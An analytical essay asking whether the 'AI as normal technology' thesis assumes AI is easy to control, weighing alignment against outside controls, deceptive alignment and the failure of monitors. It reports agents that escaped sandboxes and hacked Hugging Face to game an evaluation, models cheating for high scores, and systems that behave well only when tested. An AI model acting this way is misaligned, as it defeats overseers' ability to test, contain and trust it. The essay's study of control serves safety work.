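# Does the "AI as Normal Technology" thesis assume that AI is easy to control?

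## What the thesis claims and the terms needed to judge it

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people can keep it under their control by ordinary means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed it in an essay of that name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes them as a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton, and notes that they never called AI boring or unimportant. They were arguing against what they call the superintelligence view, that AI will far surpass human abilities and may then escape human control.

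### The three claims

Narayanan and Kapoor divide their thesis into a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool and consider it inaccurate to think of it as a humanlike intelligence. They predict that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and that its economic and social effects will unfold over decades. Their prescription is that people should treat AI as something they can and should control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They advise governments to build up society's capacity to withstand harm and to reject policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI.

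A reader may accept the thesis's description of a 2025 chatbot and still doubt its prediction about later systems. The prediction is harder to separate from the prescription, which makes the thesis difficult to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, and that their thesis is therefore as much a prescription as a prediction. If AI did go badly out of control, the prediction might have been wrong, or people might not have followed the prescription.

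Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effect on the world to be slow, but they think its capabilities are likely to keep rising indefinitely, so the thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling. In the guide, they say that readers who became more sympathetic to the thesis after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 may not have understood it, and that a breakthrough should not count against it either. They present a slow effect as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and decline to say what comes after the world of far more advanced AI that they describe.

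The guide also separates an economic argument from a safety argument. On the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not by themselves remove the obstacles to adoption. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this does not seem "particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. The safety argument is the one that may assume too much about how easy AI is to control. A reader can consistently accept one argument and not the other. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report that Thompson agrees with them about jobs and growth but expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many domains.

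### From capability to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled the debate, and their essay replaces it with capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its environment. For example, a model might be capable of drafting a flawless payment order but have no power over a bank's money because the bank hasn't given it access to the accounts.

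In the feared course of events, rising capability may lead to AI systems with more and more power, and that power may lead to loss of control. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), uses "loss of control" for the point at which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep rising, so prevention has to happen either between capability and power or between power and loss of control. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from acquiring dangerous power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by withholding power from AI systems. They are optimistic about this approach and sceptical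 of alignment as the main safeguard.

Their account of how this would happen is based on how organisations adopt technology. Before a firm lets a system make consequential decisions, the system has to perform reliably in less critical work, and one that takes its orders too literally will fail there and be redesigned. In the guide they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its technical design. They also believe that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and they say that the control problem is much more tractable if this is correct.

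This view treats power mainly as something people hand over, which is a weak or at least contested point, because a sufficiently capable system might take it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe an event of July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The incident shows that AI agents can obtain access that nobody meant them to have, though not that they can gain catastrophic power. It also happened during testing, whereas the guide places the benefits and risks of AI at deployment rather than development.

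### The rival view

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read accounts of the superintelligence view. It appeared on 3 April 2025, less than two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it trains AI systems to speed up AI research. Each generation helps to build the next, and during 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. OpenBrain writes down goals and rules for its models and trains them to follow these, but it has no way to check whether the training worked. By January 2027 its newest model could, if it escaped, hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Its authors have since explained that 2027 was their single most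 likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later joint statement by the two groups, narrows the dispute a good deal. Both groups hold that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They disagree about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor think other mechanisms of control will help to manage the effects of AI, while the AI 2027 group expects those mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so regards alignment as essential. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its use if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. The term here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and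 more cheaply.

### The terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to act as its developer or user intends. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test and it deletes the test instead of repairing the program, it is misaligned. *Control* means limits and checks, mostly outside the model, that keep harm small even if the model is misaligned. For example, payment software might block any transfer above a fixed sum unless a manager approves it. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes use "control" more broadly, to include alignment as one method among many. The narrower sense is better suited to judging their thesis, because "control without alignment" would make little sense if control included alignment.

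The essay distinguishes three ways AI can cause harm. In an *accident*, the system fails to work as designed. For example, the hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because the test data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes by using AI with ill intent, such as having a model write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. In *misalignment*, nobody intends harm and the system follows its design or instructions, but these fail to capture what people wanted. For example, a boat-racing program rewarded for points learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

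By these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face was misalignment, because no ill-intentioned user directed it and the agents pursued a good grade in a way OpenAI did not intend. It was also a failure of control. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, which are closed testing environments, and that they found a way out. The attack can be both because misalignment concerns the agents' conduct, while control concerns the barriers around them.

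*Diffusion* is the social process by which use of a technology spreads and organisations adapt to it. A review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, gives an example from law firms: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow wherever errors have serious consequences. This gives deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use, time to find faults. It does not protect against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor said in May 2026, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

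*Nonproliferation* is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as a ban on releasing open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and retrain them. *Resilience* is a society's or system's ability to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. For example, software makers who have already used AI to find and fix flaws in their own programs will suffer less when someone steals a powerful model. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, three of which they consider worthwhile whatever the future of AI. The fourth includes promoting competition, partly through open releases, and making AI widely available for defence. They concede that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so this part of their prescription depends on their prediction about AI. They advise policymakers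 to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Aligned with whom?

Alignment, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, is close to obedience, and it doesn't require the user's intent to be good. If a fraudster tells a model to write a convincing email that appears to come from a bank, and the model does so, it is aligned with its user. If it kept straying from the task, or slipped a warning to the victim into the email, it would be misaligned with him.

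The phrase "developer or user" also hides a conflict, because the two may want different things. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that refuses the fraudster follows its developer's intent over its user's. In the essay's section on misuse, "model alignment" means this kind of training. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will remain brittle, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. (The joint statement in Asterisk uses another sense, in which an aligned system behaves in accordance with "our values and expectations". The fraudster's obedient model would not be aligned in that sense.) The conflict between developer and user can disappear with an open-weight model, because a user with the means to retrain the model takes over the developer's role and decides what it should obey.

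Better alignment techniques can therefore harm safety as well as improve it. A method that makes a system follow a hospital's instructions more faithfully could also make it follow a poisoner's more faithfully, unless somebody who controls the model prevents it. This is easy to miss in the debate over misaligned superintelligence, where the fear is that the system will obey nobody.

### What the essay leaves out

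Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a deeper analysis. They argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race one another into careless use of AI, because most of the resulting accidents would happen at home. They liken civilian AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race, but grant that the comparison with nuclear weapons may suit military AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain is in an arms race with China, and the US Department of Defense is expanding its contracts with the company. Even if everything in the essay is right, it doesn't address the case of a state that takes risks with AI for military advantage.

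Within the civilian domain, the thesis may rely on some version of easy alignment, even though Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that alignment is solved. It may assume that good behaviour comes by default, that any developer can afford alignment, that a few expert organisations can achieve it, or that outside controls make it unnecessary. If it relies on outside controls, it is unclear whether they work on systems that can escape a sandbox. Someone must also apply these controls, and it is an open question whether firms, markets and regulators will. Malicious users will not, so the thesis also depends on how cheaply they can align a capable system to a destructive goal. If they can do so very cheaply, it is unclear whether governments should still reject nonproliferation.

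## Identifying which kind of easy alignment the thesis needs

"AI is easy to align" can mean several things, which differ in who has to do the work and what happens if they do not. One is *alignment by default*, the view that ordinary training yields well-behaved AI without special effort. A company that trains a model to be useful would also get a model that does what its users mean. If this view is wrong, the companies that relied on it have released misaligned systems without knowing it, and probably without preparing for it.

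*Cheap alignment* is the view that alignment takes effort, but so little that any developer can manage it. Every developer has to do the work, which is currently largely further training in which people or other AI models rate a model's answers. If one developer skips this step, only its own model is misaligned. How much harm follows depends on what that model can do and who uses it.

*Expert-only alignment* is the view that only a few skilled and well-funded organisations can align AI, however willing others are. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to want few developers, because they would expect an equally capable system built by any other organisation to be misaligned. This makes the view hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to nonproliferation.

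*Control without alignment* is the view that outside controls are enough to make AI safe to use, even if alignment stays unsolved. Most of the work moves from the developer to the deployer, who has to decide what the system may access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it. If the deployer neglects this, a possibly misaligned system acts with whatever access it has.

Alignment by default, cheap alignment and expert-only alignment are claims about what training can achieve. Control without alignment is independent of them, since someone could think alignment is hopeless but control is easy, or the reverse. We can test which of the four the normal technology thesis depends on by supposing each is false in turn and seeing which of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions lose support. Their arguments have changed somewhat since April 2025, so it helps to read the texts in chronological order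 before applying the test.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written about alignment

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a range of ways to control AI. Model alignment is one extreme, in which people leave safety decisions entirely to the system while it operates. At the other extreme, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor give both extremes a very limited role and put most of their hope in methods between the two, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a system only the access it needs.

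Narayanan and Kapoor are especially sceptical of alignment as a defence against misuse, because they think models' trained refusals are inherently brittle. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to get into a large company through one of its employees. The AI scans social media profiles, picks out people who have posted personal information, writes them personalised emails, and exploits the accounts of those who give away their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, which is doubtful for the last one but fair for the email. The harm comes from combining the tasks, which happens only in the attacker's own code. A developer could give the model more information about its users so that it could judge their intent, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this would reduce safety, because someone could extract that personal data from the model.

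This argument rests on the limited information available to a model, so it would hold even if alignment were perfect. A model that always did what its developer intended would still write the email, because it would lack the context to distinguish phishing from marketing. The argument is weaker for plainly harmful requests, such as one for complete instructions for making a nerve agent, which a model can refuse without further context. Narayanan and Kapoor do not need alignment to be easy in either case, because they rely mainly on other defences against misuse.

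"AI as Normal Technology" also places the primary defence against misalignment downstream, in the same hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity that would protect against misuse. Its case against nonproliferation is further evidence that it does not assume alignment will succeed. The paper argues that a society which relies on keeping AI in few hands will be brittle if model weights leak, if adversaries learn to train their own models, or if alignment techniques fail. It also counts letting AI systems make safety decisions, on the grounds that their developers have trained them to comply with central policies, as part of a nonproliferation mindset.

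Opponents of *AI as Normal Technology* read it in much the same way. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) lists six of the thesis's claims that it disputes. One is that control without alignment is enough to mitigate risk.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment does not seem particularly hard once the reader accepts a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle.

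In their joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two groups call alignment unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. That rules out alignment by default for current systems. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment takes little effort, since developers would presumably have achieved it already. However, the statement uses "alignment" in its broader sense, so a system could be misaligned in that sense and still obey its user fairly well.

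By September 2026, "easy" had become a less fitting word for control as well. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier claimed that control isn't particularly hard, but after the attack on Hugging Face they wrote that it is not a solved problem and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest adequately in it. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and organisational changes to ensure companies adopt them. They still expect more investment to do more good in control than in alignment, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's capabilities.

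These texts suggest that the thesis needs easy control, or at least affordable control, and does not need easy alignment.

### Removing one assumption at a time

Four of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions are relevant to the test. They argue that developers and deployers can keep accidents down, with regulation where market incentives fall short, and that people can prevent catastrophic misalignment without a technical breakthrough. They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, and that governments should reject nonproliferation. In the table below, a conclusion "stands" if their argument for it is unaffected, though it could still be false for other reasons.

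Expert-only alignment could be false either because everyone can align AI, which is cheap alignment, or because even the best laboratories cannot. The table uses the second possibility, which is more troubling.

| Conclusion | If alignment by default is false | If cheap alignment is false | If even experts cannot align AI | If control without alignment is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidents:** developers and deployers can keep them down | Stands | Stands, though fewer firms have a product fit to sell | Stands, though few products may be fit to sell | Weakened: checks still catch ordinary faults, but not misbehaviour that a system conceals |
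| **Misalignment:** people can prevent a catastrophe without a breakthrough | Stands | Stands | Stands only if controls work without help from trustworthy AI | Fails |
| **Misuse:** the main defences belong downstream | Stands | Stands, and attackers may also find alignment costly | Stands | Stands if careless deployers are the problem; doubtful if AI can defeat any barrier |
| **Nonproliferation:** governments should reject it | Stands | Weakened if a few experts can still align AI | Stands if controls work | Weakened: still hard to enforce, but wide access is no longer safe |

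The thesis is unaffected if AI is not aligned by default, since Narayanan and Kapoor already assume it isn't. It is in more trouble if alignment takes more than a little effort, because then only a few laboratories might be able to align AI. If so, a policy of wide access to the means of building powerful systems will produce many misaligned ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that outside controls will contain the misaligned systems too, but then their rejection of nonproliferation depends heavily on control. They could also answer that the experts can publish well-aligned open-weight models for everyone else to use, but this works only until somebody retrains one and undoes its alignment.

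If nobody can align AI, the argument for restricting it to experts is much weaker. With few developers, there would be fewer systems to monitor, but each would be as likely to be misaligned as any other.

The case in the last column weakens the thesis most, but it affects the conclusion about accidents less than the one about misalignment. Outside checks could still prevent many accidents, because a system with an ordinary fault, such as Epic's sepsis tool, doesn't try to hide it. The conclusion about misalignment loses its main support, which is outside control.

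Misuse is harder to classify. Attackers don't limit their own AI systems, so the argument about misuse cannot depend on such limits. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base it on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience. Whether the argument still holds when control fails depends on the cause. If deployers were careless, a defence such as an email filter works as well as it did before. But if AI systems have become able to get past any barrier people put up, they can get past the filter too, which weakens the argument about misuse as well.

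Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation also depends partly on control. Their practical objections, such as how widely the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, would still hold if control failed, but their claim that wide access makes society safer would not. Naam (2026), a technologist and writer who favours spreading AI as broadly as possible, defends a similar position in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* and acknowledges this dependence. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

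### Conditions the thesis borrows

The thesis needs easy control, and some conditions of its argument for control require a weaker form of alignment. The reading that the table supports, that the thesis needs easy control but not easy alignment, is therefore slightly too generous.

AI systems have to follow instructions well enough to sell, but they can sell without being reliable enough to work unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that alignment has been instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models. They also envisage an economy in which people increasingly specify tasks for AI systems and oversee the work, which would make little sense if the systems ignored the specifications. But the joint statement in Asterisk includes the prediction that even in 2029 a system might fail to book a flight to Paris and then lie about having done so, while still being useful wherever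 a person can check its work.

Some of the control methods also depend on AI. In the April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simpler, more reliable systems that oversee more capable but less reliable ones. Such a system is useful only if it does what the deployer wants. A deployer who uses these methods therefore relies on a weaker system being aligned well enough to help control a stronger one. This might be reasonable to count on, since weaker systems may be easier to test and less able to deceive. But it is still a form of easy alignment, and the case for control would be weaker without it.

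Another condition is that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor defend it by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that human performance at these tasks is already close to the limit that chance imposes. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is such a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. Forecasting has improved within living memory, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and later when people used better statistical methods to combine many forecasts. An observer at any earlier stage could have mistaken the best performance of the time for the limit.

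Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this misses their point, because they never said that human ability is fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so an advance in AI can raise human ability as well as AI ability. This seems right, but it helps with control only if the AI that assists people is trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that in chess, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it, though they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. If overseeing a capable AI system turned out to be one of them, the human overseer would add little, and the safeguard would amount to one AI system checking another.

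The AI Futures Project concedes that control strategies might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". Much of the disagreement over whether control is easy is therefore about how capable AI will become. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that control isn't particularly hard, given a ceiling on what AI can do relative to the people who use it. A reader who rejects that ceiling has no reason to accept the claim.

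The thesis also depends on deployers wanting to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that market forces would make them want to, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They have since admitted being too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The remaining condition is that early trials expose bad behaviour. It is the most closely tied to alignment, because Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why a badly misaligned system would never reach a position of power.

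### The early-testing argument

The argument is a response to the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, in which an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the goal literally, works out that power and resources would help it make more, and ends up using everything on Earth, including what people need to survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this misdescribes how organisations adopt technology. In their simpler example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would promptly shut it down and redesign it. Because firms extend a system's access step by step, a system that lacks common sense would fail long before it controlled anything important.

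This works only if firms withhold power until a system has passed its trials, a system that would misbehave with power also misbehaves in the trials, and the redesign after a failed trial removes the fault. All three conditions are plausible for a system that misunderstands its instructions. Misunderstanding is a kind of incompetence, and a system that can't tell what people mean when they send it to the store is unlikely to do better when they put it in charge of a factory.

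Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects that great uncertainty about a risk doesn't justify acting as if we were certain to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people would notice a dangerously misaligned system in time, not that nobody would build one. Calling the risk speculative is therefore not quite the same as assuming alignment by default, though a suspicious reader may think it is. But the label is justified only if their argument about early testing holds.

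### Why deception undermines it

The argument has a problem if a system can understand what people want but not be disposed to do it when it matters, and can behave well in trials because it recognises them as trials. In this scenario, called *deceptive alignment*, the system appears aligned during evaluation or early use and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and note that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models.

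Suppose that one system in ten has a dangerous flaw, that sound systems pass every trial, and that a firm runs ten independent trials on each system. If the flaw is taking instructions too literally, and it shows in half of all trials, a flawed system has a chance of (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, of passing all ten. Only about one in 9,000 of the systems that pass is flawed. If a flawed system instead recognises the trials and behaves well in each of them, it passes all ten, and one in ten of the systems that pass is still flawed. Even if it misbehaves in one trial in fifty, the proportion falls only to about one in twelve.

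These numbers are invented, but in general the odds that a system which has passed *n* trials is flawed are the original odds multiplied by (*q*/*s*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance that a flawed system passes a trial and *s* is the chance that a sound one does. Repeated testing is powerful when *q* is well below *s*, and close to useless when the two are nearly equal. The calculation also overstates the value of testing because it assumes that all trials are alike. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account the stakes rise at each step, so a deceptive system may not have much to gain from misbehaving until after the last trial.

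Retraining a system that fails may make matters worse. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is criticising these methods as an insider. If he is right, a firm that followed Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of shutting down and retraining each system that failed could end up with one that passes by cheating more cleverly. He says "sometimes", though, and the frequency matters a great deal.

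Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", such as communicating through unauthorised channels and exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. OpenAI used the model chiefly responsible only for internal research. In one respect this is what the early-testing argument predicts, since the bad behaviour came to light during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan make roughly this point when they say that rogue agents' behaviour became apparent while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks.

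However, AI systems' inability to hide bad behaviour is a poor safeguard if capabilities keep rising, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether a smarter version of the system would have tried to hide what it did, and how far it would have gone. Nobody can answer that from this incident, because the agents left plenty of evidence. The incident supports the claim that trials expose bad behaviour in mid-2026 systems, but it gives little reason to extend that claim to much more capable ones.

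It also casts doubt on the idea that an AI system can fail safely in a trial. The robot in Narayanan and Kapoor's example might steal some paperclips, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems before anyone had decided to deploy the model. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois. He thinks that OpenAI relied on a single assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test and with little context. A system can gain capabilities during a long task, which can create new risks, and he thinks each such change should prompt a new assessment of what the system can do and whether the task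 should continue. Such repeated testing is hard to distinguish from continuous monitoring, so the early-testing argument, which was supposed to support control, ends up depending on it.

### The reply that deception is an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection from deception in the April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that, on the superintelligence view, a deceptive system is a ticking time bomb because it will easily defeat any attempt to find out whether it is aligned. They regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should deal with during development and throughout deployment. Companies already test for it as a standard part of evaluating powerful models. Progress in AI makes deception easier, but also improves its detection. The people trying to detect it also have advantages over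 the system, because they can examine its internal workings and add defences downstream in case they miss something.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to lower *q* in the calculation above, by making deceptive systems fail more trials or by finding evidence of deception that does not depend on behaviour. This is a reasonable hope, because a firm that can read a system's internal workings does not have to wait for it to misbehave. But an engineering problem can still be a hard one that nobody solves in time. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the same passage that the usefulness of looking inside a system depends on its design and on how much people invest in the techniques. Seven months later they signed the statement that evaluations often fail to detect misalignment.

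The reply also brings their position closer to relying on alignment. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both groups list studying models' internal mechanisms and monitoring their written reasoning as research "aimed at aligning current and future AI systems". To detect deception with these methods, a developer must be able to tell whether a system is aligned, but doesn't have to know how to make it so. This requires less than solving alignment but more than control in the narrow sense, which limits the harm a system can do whatever goes on inside it.

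If necessary, Narayanan and Kapoor can do without early tests by relying on limits that apply to every system, however good its record. The joint statement's rule against giving any AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe works the same way for a deceptive system as for a sound one, provided that the limits hold. But the rule does not fit easily with their essay, in which deployers give a system access to more consequential decisions after it does well in less consequential ones. If good conduct in trials is weak evidence, deployers would have to keep the limits for as long as nobody can tell deceptive systems from sound ones, and give up some of the savings that made them want a system.

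## Checking whether AI can be controlled without being aligned

If deployers cannot count on trials to expose a deceptive system, they have to rely on limits that hold regardless of how the system is inclined to behave. Narayanan and Kapoor list many such limits in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some come from system safety, the branch of engineering that uses analysis and design to prevent accidents in complex systems, and others from cybersecurity and related areas of computing. Engineers already use most of these methods on ordinary software, which is a large part of the case that control needs no scientific breakthrough. But each method works only under certain conditions, which an AI agent may not meet as easily as ordinary software does.

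### How the controls work

Take an invented company that has an AI agent read its suppliers' invoices and pay them, 10,000 a day.

*Least privilege* is the cybersecurity principle that people and programs should have only the access their task requires. The agent has to read invoices and start payments, but it doesn't have to change the supplier bank details the company has on file. The company therefore withholds that permission, so an agent deceived by an email requesting such a change can't make it. Someone has to work out in advance what the task requires, and the permissions have to be enforced by software that the agent can't alter. The method suits narrow tasks best. A company that buys a general assistant to handle whatever comes up can't limit it to a short list of permissions without losing much of its usefulness.

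*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The company's programmers might prove that no sequence of inputs can make the payment software release more than $5,000 without a manager's signature. Such a proof covers every case, including those that no tester thought of, but only for what the specification contains. The signature rule is easy to state precisely, but a rule against paying for goods that did not arrive is harder, because the software can't directly detect what reaches the warehouse. Programmers can therefore verify the software around an AI model much more easily than the model's judgement.

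*Auditing* means assessing, before deployment and at intervals afterwards, how well a system meets its stated goals. An auditor could pick 500 payments from the past quarter and trace each one to a delivery note. This requires records the agent can't edit and a representative sample of its work. If the agent might recognise an audit and behave better during it, the auditor also has to deal with deception during testing.

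*Monitoring* happens in real time and lets a person step in when the system departs from its expected behaviour. It requires a usable description of that behaviour and a person with the time and authority to act. The company's agent makes a payment about every nine seconds, day and night, so nobody can check them all. Narayanan and Kapoor reject human approval of every action partly for this reason. They expect the person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor.

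Monitoring reduces the number of payments a person has to review, but may not reduce it enough. Suppose ten of a day's 10,000 payments are wrong, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer then gets about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. After a few weeks, many reviewers would start dismissing alerts without checking them.

Other controls limit the damage once something has gone wrong. A *fail-safe* uses a simple rule or a hard-coded action to put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. If the agent crashes or returns something unreadable, the payment software holds the payment. This works because delaying a payment by a day does little harm, but a system that helps run a ventilator can't simply stop. It also works only if something other than the AI can recognise the malfunction, and a correctly formatted payment to the wrong account doesn't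 look like one.

A *circuit breaker* stops operations automatically when a measure passes a preset threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is stock trading, where the Flash Crash of 2010 led to new circuit breakers. The company could halt payments when the day's total to new suppliers passes $20,000. A circuit breaker works only if the measure is easy to track and jumps before most of the harm occurs. A fraud that takes $300 a day would stay under the $20,000 threshold for years.

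Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making an AI system's actions *reversible*, an idea they borrow from research on how people interact with computers. The company might keep each payment pending for a day, so that it can still cancel the payment if a supplier complains. But this works only if somebody notices the error within that day, and some actions, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

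Apart from auditing, none of these methods involves examining the agent's goals. The payment software blocks an unsigned $40,000 transfer whether the agent misread a decimal point, took an instruction too literally or meant to steal. This makes it possible in principle to control an agent without aligning it.

### Why safeguards have to fail separately

A company would normally use several of these controls together, so that if one fails, another may still work. This adds less protection if the controls fail for the same reasons.

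Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a day, 0.1% of them are wrong, and the software caps each payment at $5,000. With no other control, the company could lose up to $50,000 a day on the ten wrong payments. If it adds a monitor that catches 90% of errors, one wrong payment gets through on an average day, for a loss of at most $5,000.

If each wrong payment has a one-in-ten chance of slipping past the monitor, independently of the others, three or more get through on about 7% of days, and all ten get through about once in ten billion days. But if the agent and the monitor run on the same language model, they may share a weakness. If that model mistakes a certain kind of forged invoice for a genuine one, then on a day when all ten wrong payments are for invoices of that kind, all ten get through. The limit on the company's loss is then $50,000, the same as with no monitor.

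A company that checks only the monitor's average catch rate would probably miss such days if they were rare. If they make up one day in a hundred, the long-run catch rate falls only from 90% to about 89%, and the average limit on the daily loss rises from $5,000 to $5,450. But the chance that all ten errors get through rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. If two safeguards fail independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, both fail together with probability *ab*. If a shared cause can also defeat both, with probability *c*, the probability that both fail becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*, which can't fall below *c* however good each safeguard is. With *a* and *b* both at 1%, independent safeguards fail together once in 10,000 cases. Adding a shared cause with a probability of 1% raises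 that to about once in 100.

A second monitor that runs on the same model would therefore add little. The company would do better with a different kind of check, such as matching each invoice against the warehouse's delivery records. Different models that learned from much the same data may also make the same mistakes, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that simpler AI systems could oversee more capable ones.

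The $5,000 cap does not depend on anyone recognising an error, so it still works when the monitor fails. But it keeps the loss to $50,000 only because there are ten errors. If the agent sent all 10,000 payments to the wrong account, the cap would allow a loss of $50 million. A circuit breaker on the daily total would help, but a company that usually pays out $4 million a day can't set it much lower than that. Limits of this kind always put a maximum on the loss, but that maximum rises with the amount of useful work the deployer wants from the system.

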